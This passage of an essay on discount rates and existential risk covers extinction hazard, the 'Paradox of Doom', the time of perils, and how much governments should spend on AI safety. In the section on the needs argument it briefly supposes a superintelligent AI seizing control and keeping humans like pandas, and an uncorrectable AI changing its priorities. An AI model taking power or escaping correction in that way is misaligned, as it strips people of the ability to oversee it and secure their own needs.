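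Ng (2018), in *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, illustrates the distinction with a house in bushfire country. The more likely the house is to burn down, the less sense it makes to redecorate, but the same danger can be a good reason to clear the brush around the house. Similarly, extinction hazard is a reason to discount the benefits of projects that leave it unchanged, but if a project would reduce the hazard, that reduction should be counted as a benefit. Ng complains that most analyses ignore this and take δ as given.

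Treating δ, the discount rate for extinction risk, as fixed leads to an error when a project is meant to prevent extinction. Suppose humanity faces an extinction risk of 0.2 percent a year, half of it from engineered pathogens, and a treaty would permanently remove that half. If welfare is constant, the future is worth 1/0.002, or 500 years of present welfare, without the treaty and 1/0.001, or 1,000 years, with it. The treaty is therefore worth 500 years of present welfare. An economist who keeps δ at 0.2 percent will get 500 years in both cases and conclude that the treaty is worth nothing.

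She might notice that she has left out the extinctions that the treaty would prevent. Pathogens make up half of the hazard, so without the treaty there is a one in two chance that they would eventually end humanity. If she values the future that the treaty would save at her old rate of 0.2 percent, she gets 500 years, and half of that is 250. This is half of the right answer, because her old rate still includes the danger from pathogens, which the treaty removes. At the remaining rate of 0.1 percent, that future is worth 1,000 years, and half of that is 500.

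Pure time preference is different, because a treaty does not change when later people live. If the economist also discounts welfare by 0.5 percent a year just because it comes later, the future is worth 143 years without the treaty and 167 with it, so the treaty is worth 24 years.

The same problem can arise with the British Green Book, which adds 1 percent to its discount rate for catastrophic risk. That makes sense for a railway, because few people would use it after a catastrophe. An official appraising a programme to prevent the catastrophe should leave out the part of the 1 percent that reflects the risk the programme would remove.

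Whether a decision-maker should treat a hazard as fixed depends on what she can do about it. A flood agency can prevent neither a nuclear war nor an asteroid strike, so it may discount for both. The world's governments together could remove much of the hazard that people have created, so they should not treat Stern's 0.1 percent as fixed when deciding whether to do so.

### The Paradox of Doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025) claim in *The Paradox of Doom* that acknowledging a higher risk of extinction makes people less inclined to prevent it. They reach this conclusion by comparing the risk that one person dies with the risk that everybody does.

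In each period of their model, humanity ends with probability M. If it survives, each person dies with probability m, whatever their age. A selfish person enjoys consumption in period t only if both she and humanity are still there, so her expected lifetime welfare is the sum of

(1 − M)^t × (1 − m)^t × u(c_t)

over all periods. She has no reason to distinguish between the two risks, since either would end her consumption, and she discounts at a rate of roughly m + M.

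Now suppose that she cares equally about everyone in her family line, and that people have children at a rate b. As long as humanity survives, the family's size changes by a factor of (1 + b)(1 − m) each period. If births replace deaths, this product is 1, m drops out, and the discount factor is 1 − M. M remains because extinction would leave nobody to have children. Pigou's landowner may die before his oaks are ready to fell, but his great-grandchildren can fell them as long as humanity survives.

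Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary view, in which what matters is the survival of a person's genes. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so replacing each person who dies with one child does not fully make up for the loss, and m still matters to some extent. The table assumes a constant population and an m of 1.25 percent, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 80 years. The genetic row gives m half its usual weight, purely for illustration.

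| What a person cares about | Discount factor | Rate if M is 0.1% | Rate if M is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own consumption | (1 − M)(1 − m) | 1.35% | 2.24% |
| Her genes | (1 − M)(1 − m)^½ | 0.73% | 1.62% |
| Her family line, or society as a whole | 1 − M | 0.1% | 1% |

Raising M increases the rate by about the same amount in every row. Growiec and Prettner infer that a society that learned it was in greater danger would become more impatient and invest less in preventing extinction, which would increase the danger further.

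The model supports the inference about impatience but not the one about prevention, because nobody in it can spend anything to change M. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge an exception: people might expect a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI capabilities, to lower M. But this exception covers every measure that anyone would seriously propose, since a vaccine programme, for example, that nobody expected to work would be a bad investment at any discount rate. The paradox applies to schools, canals and other investments that leave the risk of extinction unchanged.

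The paradox is still partly true. Permanently cutting the annual extinction hazard by 0.1 percentage points is worth 500 years of present welfare if the hazard falls from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, but only 11 years if it falls from 1 to 0.9 percent, because something else would probably end humanity soon anyway. Delay also reduces the value of prevention. If research would take fifty years to provide any protection, a hazard of 1 percent a year means a 39 percent chance that humanity ends before anyone benefits. In both cases, prevention is worth less because of hazards it does not remove, not because people have become impatient.

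The paradox is also a weak explanation of why governments spend so little on prevention now. Growiec and Prettner observe that politicians behave as if M were roughly zero, in which case it cannot be making them impatient. Even if they did account for M, adding a tenth of a percentage point for extinction would hardly change ordinary discount rates. Experiments put people's average rate at about 33 percent a year, and macroeconomic models typically use about 5 percent.

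### Why a high risk can make prevention worth less

A related result from Thorstad, building on a model of Ord's, avoids both of the economist's errors. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the probability that humanity ends in any given century, and count a century only if humanity gets through it. The future is then worth

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, this comes to four centuries' worth of welfare, and at 0.1 percent it comes to 999. Now suppose an action reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and does not affect later centuries. It saves humanity with probability fr. If it does, people gain the present century and everything that follows, which is worth v + v(1 − r)/r, or v/r. The expected gain is

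fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk makes the action more likely to save humanity but also shortens the future that the action saves. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of welfare whether the risk was 20 percent or 2 percent, and eliminating it is worth one century. However, a reduction of a fixed number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Lowering the risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth five years of welfare, while lowering it from 2 to 1 percent is worth fifty.

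Thorstad counts the reduction in this century's hazard as a gain and discounts only for later hazards, which the action cannot change, so his calculation is consistent with Ng's distinction. Ng noted that a higher risk of fire could make clearing the brush either more or less worthwhile. Later hazards justify much of the discounting that others have wanted to base on pure time preference, and Thorstad suggests that people who doubt the overwhelming importance of the far future could rely on those hazards instead.

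A gain of fv is still large by ordinary standards, since a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth ten years of everybody's welfare. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that reducing the risk has astronomical value, so that even a tiny reduction outweighs almost anything else a person could do. If an action reduces this century's risk by a trillionth of its size, and eight billion people are alive throughout the century, the gain is about ten months of one person's life, which is less than many charities can achieve.

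He tests the result by changing the assumptions in two ways, and neither makes the value of reducing the risk astronomical. If each century is worth more than the last by the same amount, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, cutting this century's 20 percent risk by 10 percent is worth half as much as the present century, instead of a tenth. If every century has the same value but the action lowers the risk by 10 percent in all of them, it is worth five-ninths of a century.

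### Whether the danger will pass

The result changes dramatically if the risk is high now but will fall later, a view that Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries, including this one, and then drops to a much lower level. If V_safe is the value of the future from that point on, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe.

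The first term covers the dangerous period and is always less than fv. The second covers the safe future, which humanity reaches because of the action if the action saves it, with probability fr, and it then survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, with probability (1 − r)^(N−1). The table gives the value of a 10 percent cut in a present risk of 20 percent, measured in centuries of present welfare. If the risk stayed at 20 percent forever, the cut would be worth 0.1 centuries.

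| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 27 | 3 |

If people believe the period of danger will be short, they should do more about a bigger present threat, as the ordinary view holds and contrary to the Paradox of Doom. For example, if the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1 percent, cutting the present risk by a tenth is worth about 2 centuries when that risk is 2 percent and 16 when it is 20 percent.

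The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its own inventions, and Ord expects it to acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a large enough reduction in the risk of extinction. If a government responsible for 5 percent of the world's population became responsible for everyone, it would have twenty times as many people in its care. Its reasons to prevent extinction might then be twenty times as strong, but the table's larger values require the risk itself to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

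Leopold Aschenbrenner has an economic argument that the risk of extinction will eventually fall, which Thorstad considers among the best. In his growth model, producing consumer goods raises the risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra goods add less to their welfare and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources well moves workers and research into safety. Under suitable assumptions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the dangers people fear most, such as engineered pathogens and rogue AI, come from new technology rather than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. A device that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Countries may not allocate their resources well either, because each would rather let the others pay for global safety.

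Settling other planets, which some people hope will make humanity safer, would protect against asteroids and volcanoes. But by Ord's estimates, natural causes make up less than a thousandth of the total risk, and settlers could carry a pathogen to Mars. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI might end the dangerous period by managing the other risks.

These objections show that nobody has good evidence that the risk will fall soon and steeply, but they are not evidence that it will stay at 20 percent. Humanity could not have survived 3,000 centuries at that level, so the risk must have changed at least once, and it might change again in either direction. More powerful technology could raise it further.

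People who are unsure how the risk will change should average over the possibilities, and the optimistic ones then strongly affect the result. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk will stay at 20 percent per century for two centuries and then fall to 0.01 percent, and a 90 percent chance that it will stay at 20 percent forever. The 10 percent cut in risk is then worth about 16 centuries of present welfare. Even if she lowers the first probability to 1 percent, the cut is worth 1.7 centuries, or 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay constant. Almost all of that value comes from a scenario she thinks very unlikely, and she can't reliably tell whether its probability is 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

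## Whether the needs argument holds when AI puts those needs at risk

The needs argument allows a generation to discount later people's welfare once it has secured their basic needs. Some people expect advanced AI to secure those needs better than any government has, by making food, medicine and energy very cheap. Others expect it to leave people destitute, powerless or dead. This makes the needs argument awkward for deciding how much to spend on AI safety, because a government would have to assume the good outcome that the spending is meant to bring about.

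In *Longtermist political philosophy*, Barrett and Schmidt name AI among the possible causes of extinction and of a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover. They also discuss futures that avoid both but go less well than they could, for example under repressive governments. The table shows what the three readings of the needs argument imply for four outcomes, including a permanent loss of control that leaves people well fed.

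| Outcome | Benefits count for less if the recipient has enough | A generation may favour itself once it has secured later needs | The duty to save ends once just institutions are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Extra wealth for later people counts for little | Discounting is permissible | No further duty to save |
| Collapse | Later people's losses count in full | Discounting is not permissible | The duty to save continues |
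| Loss of control, needs met | The loss looks small | Discounting seems permissible | People have failed to preserve just institutions |
| Extinction | Nobody is left to have too little | There are no later needs to secure | There are no institutions, and nobody to lack them |

### Abundance

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on how people today can affect the distant future, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time, free from unnecessary suffering and war. If AI were certain to produce such a world by 2076, hardly anyone would ask the poor of 2026 to go without things they need to make it even richer. Timmer mentions one possible reason, which is that giving the claims of very well-off people the same consideration as those of deprived people may disrespect the deprived.

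The needs argument is therefore most convincing if AI brings abundance, but that is also when δ is least needed. Suppose AI made consumption grow by 10 percent a year for 30 years. People would then be about 20 times as rich, and with an η of 1 an extra pound would do them a twentieth as much good. The wealth term ηg would already protect the poor of 2026 from having to save for them. Adding a positive δ would also discount the headaches of people in 2076, which would hurt just as much however rich those people were.

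A strict version of the needs argument might not allow discounting even in utopia. Rendall discusses the black hole problem, an objection to the sufficiency view. Some people have illnesses that medicine can ease only slightly, at enormous cost, and others have incurable diseases that further research might one day treat. If needs have absolute priority, society must keep spending on these patients before it does anything for people who are better off, and it never reaches the point where everyone's needs are secure. A supporter can reply that people are entitled to good ordinary health care but not to every possible improvement. This reply is sensible, but it lets the discount begin while some people are still badly off.

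### Collapse and the trouble with averages

In 1995 Thomas Schelling warned that even if growth made people richer on average by 2095, many of those who suffered most from climate change would still be poorer than people in rich countries already were. If a government discounts benefits to a poor farmer because his generation is rich, it commits the ecological fallacy of treating a group's average as if it were true of each member.

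Rendall argues that Schelling then made the same mistake. Schelling thought that money would do more good if rich countries spent it on the poor of his own day, because developing countries would keep growing. Rendall replies that we must distinguish between possible futures as well as between people. Even if later generations are richer on average across all possible futures, that average does not help them in a future where a catastrophe has made them poor. He borrows an example from the philosopher Hugh Lazenby, in which someone secretly tosses a coin that will bring Lazenby a vast fortune if it lands heads. The coin lands tails, and Lazenby gains nothing from having had the chance.

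The error can be large. Suppose economists expect consumption to grow by 2 percent a year and use an η of 1 and a δ of zero. Their discount rate on goods is then 2 percent, which divides a loss in year 100 by e², or about 7.4. That is correct if people in year 100 are 7.4 times as rich as people today. If AI has instead caused a collapse that leaves them no richer than people today, the loss should count in full, and the economists have understated it by a factor of 7.4. If the survivors have half of what people have now, each unit does them twice as much good as it would do today, and the factor is about 15. With an η of 2, the factor for those same survivors would be about 220.

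Ordinary projects are much less vulnerable to this error. Imagine that the collapse that halves consumption has a probability of 1 percent, and that growth continues otherwise. With an η of 1, a road that provides the same benefit in year 100 whatever happens should have a weight of

0.99 × 0.135 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.154,

which is only 14 percent more than the 0.135 that the economists would use. But a grain store that people open only after a collapse provides its whole benefit in the 1 percent case. Its weight should be 0.01 × 2, or 0.02, and the 2 percent rate gives it 0.00135.

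Tarsney (2017), in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, explains why choosing a better rate would not solve the problem. He imagines giving up a unit of consumption for one of two people, the first of whom would receive it in 50 years and the second in 100. Both will live on half of what he has. With an η of 1, the unit is worth twice as much to either of them as it is to him. An economist could express this as an annual discount rate of −1.4 percent for the first person and −0.7 percent for the second, but each rate doubles the unit's value over the full period. The difference in value depends entirely on how poor the recipient is, whatever the date. A rate based on average growth works only when the date is a good guide to how rich the recipient will be, which is not the case after a catastrophe.

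Economists have tried to account for bad futures with a single discount rate. Weitzman proposed discounting very distant effects at the rate for the least optimistic scenario, because compounding makes the weight of the other scenarios negligible. With a 99 percent chance of 2 percent growth, a 1 percent chance of no growth and an η of 1, the no-growth scenario accounts for 7 percent of the total weight in year 100 and 97 percent in year 400. This accounts for the possibility of low growth, but Rendall notes that with enough pure time preference the rate could still be positive, and a distant catastrophe would count for almost nothing.

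Collapse also kills people, and greater wealth does not reduce that loss. Tarsney gives the example of someone who consumes $50,000 a year for 100 years. If her consumption falls to $40,000 a year, she loses $1 million of consumption over her life but only a tenth of her lifetime well-being, because the last $10,000 each year did her the least good. If she instead keeps consuming $50,000 a year but dies at 80, she also loses $1 million of consumption, but a fifth of her lifetime well-being.

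Discounting by date can even make a collapse look attractive. In the earlier example with three generations and weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4, steadily rising welfare of 10, 20 and 30 scored 27.5, whether the weights went by date or by rank from the worst off upwards. Now suppose AI produces a boom and then a collapse, so that welfare is 20, 30 and 5. The scores are

by date: 20 + 15 + 1.25 = 36.25

by rank: 5 + 10 + 7.5 = 22.5.

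Discounting by date ranks the collapse well above steady growth, even though the collapse produces less total welfare and leaves the third generation with only half of the 10 units it needs. Rank discounting favors steady growth because it gives the deprived generation the greatest weight. If the boom had continued and the third generation had reached 40, both methods would have given a value of 45. The collapse therefore lowers the discounted value by 8.75 points by date and 22.5 by rank. Tarsney doesn't object to rank discounting, but he doubts that a yearly rate can approximate it.

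People who put needs first can also deal with the risk of collapse directly. In *Climate Change and the Threat of Disaster*, Rendall (2011) proposed that governments should minimise expected deprivation per person, which depends on the share of all present and future people who are at risk, how likely they are to fall below the threshold, and how severe their deprivation would be. His 2019 article gives an example. If there is a 1 percent chance that carbon emissions will impoverish three billion people in every century for 100,000 years, the expected number of impoverished people is 30 billion, almost four times today's population. A δ of 2 percent, applied from the present, would reduce that figure to the equivalent of 15 million.

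Minimising deprivation does not always favour caution, because AI might also end existing poverty. Suppose that 800 million of the world's eight billion people are deprived, and that a new AI system would either free all of them from deprivation or cause a collapse that deprives everyone. If the effects last for one generation, the system raises expected deprivation only if the chance of collapse is above 10 percent. If poverty would have ended after one generation without the system, but a collapse would last for ten, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Any extra wealth that AI might bring to people who already have enough does not affect either threshold.

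### Comfort without control

*Beyond Existential Risk* counts it as an existential catastrophe if a superintelligent AI takes power from humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves human beings "as we have done with giant pandas". People might also hand over control voluntarily. In either case, they could have plenty of food and excellent doctors but no influence over anything important.

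A supporter of the needs argument could object to this outcome by claiming that self-government is a basic need. That claim is hard to defend under the test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which counts food as a need but not opera, because many people have led healthy and satisfying lives under kings they did not choose. Schuppert's more demanding view, that future people should be able to choose how to meet their needs, helps a little. It would rule out a system that gave everyone the same food, but not one that let people choose what they ate while giving them no say in who ran the system.

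A better objection is that an outcome can meet people's needs without securing them. Pandas in a reserve have enough bamboo for as long as their keepers keep providing it. If an AI system that nobody could correct changed its priorities in 2150, people could not restore their food supply. People today also depend on power grids that none of them controls individually, but engineers can repair a grid when it fails. So the present generation could not claim to have secured later people's needs unless it had very good reason to trust the system indefinitely.

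If people did have such a reason, they could still object on Rawls's grounds. Rawls holds that each generation has a duty to preserve just institutions for later ones, and a society whose members cannot change their laws no longer has just institutions, even if everyone's basic needs are met. This objection depends on the value of justice and liberty, so anyone who makes it accepts that present people owe later people more than their basic needs.

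The needs argument can also lead people to underestimate the harm of giving an AI system control. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a strong world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but would make civilisation 5 percent less valuable at all later times. The essay argues that this trade is a bad one, since a certain loss of 5 percent is worse than a 1 percent chance of losing everything. Suppose an AI system offered the same trade, and everyone would remain above the needs threshold. A person who ignored all welfare above the threshold would give the 5 percent loss no weight, and would hand over control to spare eight billion people a 1 percent chance of death. A constant δ would not have this effect if both losses began at the same time, because it would shrink them equally.

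### Extinction and the missing complaint

*Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics* describes sufficientarianism as mainly concerned with people who are below the threshold or at risk of falling short of it. After extinction there are no such people. Meyer and Roser's account of harm does not change this, because a person who never exists is not below any threshold.

On a pure needs view, killing everyone alive is wrong. But suppose one AI disaster would kill all eight billion people, while another would kill seven billion and leave a billion survivors whose descendants would live in misery for centuries. On this view the second disaster is worse, because more people go without what they need. There would be nothing to regret if people died out peacefully because they stopped having children. And if only unmet needs count, the end of humanity might even be an improvement, since any long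 future will contain some people who have too little.

Rank discounting has the same difficulty. If humanity ends after two generations with welfare of 20 and 30, the score depends on whether we count the missing third generation. Leaving it out gives 20 + 15 = 35, which is better than steady growth at 27.5. Counting its welfare as zero gives 0 + 10 + 7.5 = 17.5, which is worse than the collapse at 22.5. (Discounting by date gives 35 in both cases.) Someone who wants extinction to score badly will prefer to count the missing generation as zero. But that treats never being born as the most extreme deprivation, and would make every couple who decided against having a child responsible for someone being as badly off as possible.

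Rendall's measure of deprivation per person provides one possible answer. If 800 million of eight billion people are deprived and humanity ends now, a tenth of the people it counts are deprived. If another 80 billion people live later and all have enough, the share falls to about 0.9 percent. Taken literally, the measure gives a reason to prevent extinction, provided that later people will mostly do well. But this is a strange reason to want humanity to continue, because the additional people lower the share without helping any of the 800 million. Rendall qualified his conclusion that lasting impoverishment outweighs present poverty with the words "barring the chance of human extinction".

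Samuel Scheffler, whose idea of a limited duty to others Arrow borrowed, bases his case for humanity's survival on what living people care about. As the New Statesman (2020) describes his view, most people would despair if humanity faced imminent extinction, and many of their projects presuppose later generations. Medical researchers, for example, know they may die before others reach their goals. This gives living people a further, probably serious, complaint against extinction. But the success of a research programme is hard to describe as a basic need, and the complaint is no greater if extinction prevents a trillion lives rather than a billion.

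Contractualists ask which principles people could agree to or reasonably reject. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People now alive could reasonably reject a principle that let a company risk their lives for profit, but people who will never exist cannot reject anything, so the complaint again belongs to the living. Rawls's imagined choice has a similar limitation, because the people making it exist and so already know that no earlier generation wiped out humanity. They could object to inheriting a danger that might kill them, but they have no stake in lives that might never begin.

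Rendall uses Scanlon's theory only to explain when people may refuse to make sacrifices for others. To explain what people may do to others, he uses what Parfit called Kantian contractualism, which requires principles that everyone could rationally accept. On this theory, people always have sufficient reason to accept principles that lead to the impartially best outcome. A Kantian contractualist can therefore condemn extinction if a world without people is impartially worse. But she has to judge that world to be worse before she can use the theory, and that judgement does not depend on needs.

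Even if people who never exist have no claims at all, that would not justify a positive δ. Tarsney points out that a falling weight could roughly track the replacement of living people by new ones over the next 90 or 100 years. After that, almost nobody alive today will be left, so there is no reason for the weight to keep falling.

### A discount that depends on the outcome

The best reply for a supporter of the needs argument is to discount later welfare only in outcomes where people's needs are secure. Rendall's procedure for defensible discounting is similar. He would list the possible futures and apply his rule about sacrifice in each one. The rule disregards benefits to people who will be much better off anyway, unless providing those benefits requires no sacrifice, and it discounts everything else only to a limited extent, if at all. He would then multiply each future's result by its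 probability and add up the results. A supporter of the needs argument would follow the same steps, but would instead disregard or discount benefits to people above the needs threshold.

The reply must specify how the discount applies. If it applied only to outcomes in which everyone has enough, a disaster could score higher than a good outcome. For example, when welfare is 20, 30 and 40, everyone has enough, so the discount applies and the score is 45. If the 40 falls to 5, someone's needs are unmet, so nothing is discounted and the score rises to 55. To avoid this, the discount must apply in every outcome, but only to the part of each person's welfare above the threshold.

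The table compares two versions of this rule. Both discount welfare above 10 according to when people live, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. One version gives each unit up to 10 a weight of four, regardless of when people live. The other gives no credit for meeting needs, but subtracts four points for each unit by which someone falls short of 10.

| Future | Welfare | Score if meeting needs adds value | Score if only unmet needs count |
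|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 10, 20, 30 | 130 | 10 |
| Boom, then collapse | 20, 30, 5 | 120 | 0 |
| Boom, then extinction | 20, 30 | 100 | 20 |

In both versions, the collapse scores 10 points below steady growth, so the reply works for collapse. But extinction is the worst future in one version and the best in the other. The two scores differ by 40 points for every generation that exists, because only one version gives a life at the threshold a value of 40.

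Over a longer future, that value matters more than anything else in the calculation. Suppose humanity survives for a hundred more generations after the boom, each with a welfare of 30. Their survival adds about 4,010 points if meeting needs adds value and only 10 if it doesn't, because the discount soon eliminates everything above the threshold. Limiting the discount to people who have enough therefore isn't sufficient on its own to give much weight to preventing extinction, since the people who would never be born might have had plenty.

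A supporter can avoid this by saying that it is good for people to exist with their needs met. That seems more plausible than preferring extinction to steady growth, but it implies that a hundred generations living exactly at the threshold would add 4,000 points, almost as many as a hundred generations living three times as well. The claim also goes far beyond the modest idea that people are entitled to enough if they exist.

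This reply would leave very little of ordinary discounting in place. A transport ministry could still use a single rate for roads, which provide most of their benefits in futures that go reasonably well, but a ministry deciding how many emergency food stores to build could not use that rate, because people would use the stores only when their needs were no longer secure. Tarsney would keep the main kinds of loss separate: ordinary consumption, environmental goods that are hard to replace, disease and displacement among the worst off, deaths, and the risk of global catastrophe. He would then ask separately how much sacrifice the present generation owes.

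Officials would also have to decide when needs are secure enough, and they could not rely on whichever forecast they found most convincing. In Rendall's example about extreme global warming, someone who is 90 percent confident in experts who put the risk at 1 in 100, and 10 percent confident in an expert who puts it at 1 in 20, should use the weighted average, 14 in 1,000. Nordhaus worried that taking every apocalyptic possibility seriously would leave people drowning "in a sea of anxiety". Rendall answers that for most imagined disasters there is no more reason to fear acting than not acting. Only a few threats, he says, such as climate change and nuclear war, have a well-understood cause, though he expects new technology to add more. Whether AI is already one of them is open to dispute, and *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post, notes that some suspected risks may not exist.

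The same post suggests that the danger from superintelligent AI might be temporary, because the risk may not persist if people survive the technology's introduction. A government might then be able to say with some confidence that later people's needs were secure, and begin to discount their welfare beyond those needs. But by then it would already have made its most important decisions about AI, so the discount would come too late to affect them.

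## How far the value of reducing AI risk depends on the rate

Suppose a government could pay for safety research that lowers the chance of AI causing human extinction ten years from now by one percentage point, say from 5 percent to 4. If population and average welfare would otherwise stay constant, the research is worth

0.01 × e^(−10δ)/δ

years of present world welfare. The table compares this with its value to someone who cares only about people already alive, assuming that each of them has 40 years left and so would lose the last 30.

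| Whose welfare counts | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, including people not yet born | 9.9 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Only people alive now | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Share of the total that comes from people alive now | 3% | 26% | 59% |

Raising δ from 0.1 to 3 percent divides the value of the research by forty, mostly because people who are not yet born then add little to the total. For this decision, a δ of 3 percent has much the same effect as leaving future generations out. Someone who ignored the unborn but counted every remaining year of living people's lives in full would value the research at 0.3 years, which is more than the 0.25 years it is worth to someone who counts everyone who will ever live and discounts at 3 percent.

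Still, 0.3 years is more than three months of everybody's welfare. If the research used up a day of the world's welfare, it would be worth doing on every row of the table, and Beard and Kaczmarek would be right that time preference hardly matters. If it used up a year's welfare, it would be worth doing only if δ were below about 0.9 percent. Even with no pure time preference, a 1 percent yearly hazard from other dangers would lower the value to 0.90 years, as in the middle column.

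### When the danger comes

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, but these differences matter less than the choice of δ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists dates from 2027 to 2047 for "transformative AI", which would let unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people.

The forecasts are for different events. Leopold Aschenbrenner and, separately, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave 2027 as the year when AI could take over AI research. In April 2026, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the first general AI system was 2032. For transformative AI, a model by the research group Epoch AI gives 2033 and one by Ajeya Cotra gives 2040. The latest date, 2047, is from a survey in which AI researchers saw an even chance by then of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.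 None of these is a forecast of extinction, which might follow at once, much later or never.

If extinction would come either 2 or 24 years from now, a δ of 1 percent weights welfare at 0.98 at the earlier date and 0.79 at the later one, so preventing one percentage point of risk is worth 0.98 or 0.79 years. Raising δ from 1 to 1.2 percent would lower the value about as much as this delay does. At a δ of 3 percent, the delay halves the value, from 0.31 to 0.16 years. The delay matters most to someone who cares only about the living, because people with 40 years left would lose 38 of them if extinction came in 2 years and 16 if it came in 24.

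The date when an AI system arrives has a larger effect on what anyone can do about the risk, because research that takes fifteen years can't help if the system arrives in two.

### What people alive today would pay

If the lives of living people are worth this much, a government may be able to justify spending on prevention without any view about δ. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make this case with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They propose an American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

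Fewer than nine billion people are alive, so any given American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The programme would therefore save more than 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount the benefits at 7 percent a year. This leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive.

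The programme would pass at any discount rate up to about 12 percent, because compounding has little effect over ten years. The result depends far more on how well the programme is assumed to work. If it lowered the risk by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1, it would fail at a 7 percent discount rate. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a large set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They consider this a modest claim, and their best estimate is five times higher, but both figures are judgements.

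At most $10 billion of the cost is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for preventing pandemics. The calculation for the whole package therefore does not show that the AI part is worthwhile. By the same method, though, spending $10 billion on AI safety and governance would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

Concern for living people does not justify every measure that someone with a δ near zero would want. Shulman and Thornley give the example of refuges, which would save few of the people now alive but could let a small group survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilisation. They would let governments fund such projects as far as citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds, and note that $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion.

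They also argue that going beyond cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk only a little further, partly because each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. In their example, engineered pathogens pose an existential risk of 1 percent, and safer laboratory research and an early-warning network would each halve that risk. The first measure adopted would reduce it by half a percentage point, and the second by only a quarter of a point.

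But a quarter of a point is small only in comparison with the half. If the extinction would otherwise come in ten years, a quarter-point reduction in its risk is worth about 2.5 years of world welfare at a δ of 0.1 percent, and only 27 days if only people now alive count. A government would give up six months' welfare for the second measure only if it counted later generations and used a δ below about 0.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley reply that voters would never accept sacrifices on that scale. They may be right, but voters' opposition would keep a democracy from adopting the measure without making it less valuable.

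### Jones's estimate for AI

The economist Charles Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

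Jones's model allows that spending may achieve little. It assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction in ten years' time. Half of that risk would remain however much society spent, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. An average American has 40 years left now and will have 30 left then. With a discount of 1 percent a year over the ten years, those 30 years are worth about 120 years of consumption. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, even if it gives no weight to future generations. If it also counts one future generation as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5 percent.

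These percentages seem much too high given Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP. It lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only 0.4 years (a third of a percentage point of 120 years). The model appears to include the full effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. If the cost of all ten is included, the baseline assumptions justify spending for the sake of the living only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. At a risk of 5 percent, the lower of the median answers he reports from a large survey of AI researchers, they would justify spending about 8 percent of GDP a year.

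With the full cost included, δ determines whether to spend anything on reducing a 1 percent risk, and how much. If everyone who would ever live counts, and population and welfare stay constant, the best amount to spend is about 29 percent of GDP a year at a δ of 0.1 percent, 4 percent at a δ of 1 percent, and nothing at a δ of 3 percent. Jones's informal argument still holds, because a measure that removed a 1 percent risk would be worth $100,000 to each person. But whether such measures exist at an acceptable price depends on how effective the spending is, and Jones's value for that effectiveness is a guess.

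### Risking extinction for abundance

So far the question has been how much to pay for safety. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), Jones asks whether to use a dangerous technology at all if it might make people very rich. In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by about 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. All the growth and risk arrive immediately, and survivors consume the higher amount forever.

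Write g for the growth rate, h for the yearly chance of extinction, N for the population and u for the welfare that a person gets from consumption. Using the AI for T years then has an expected value of

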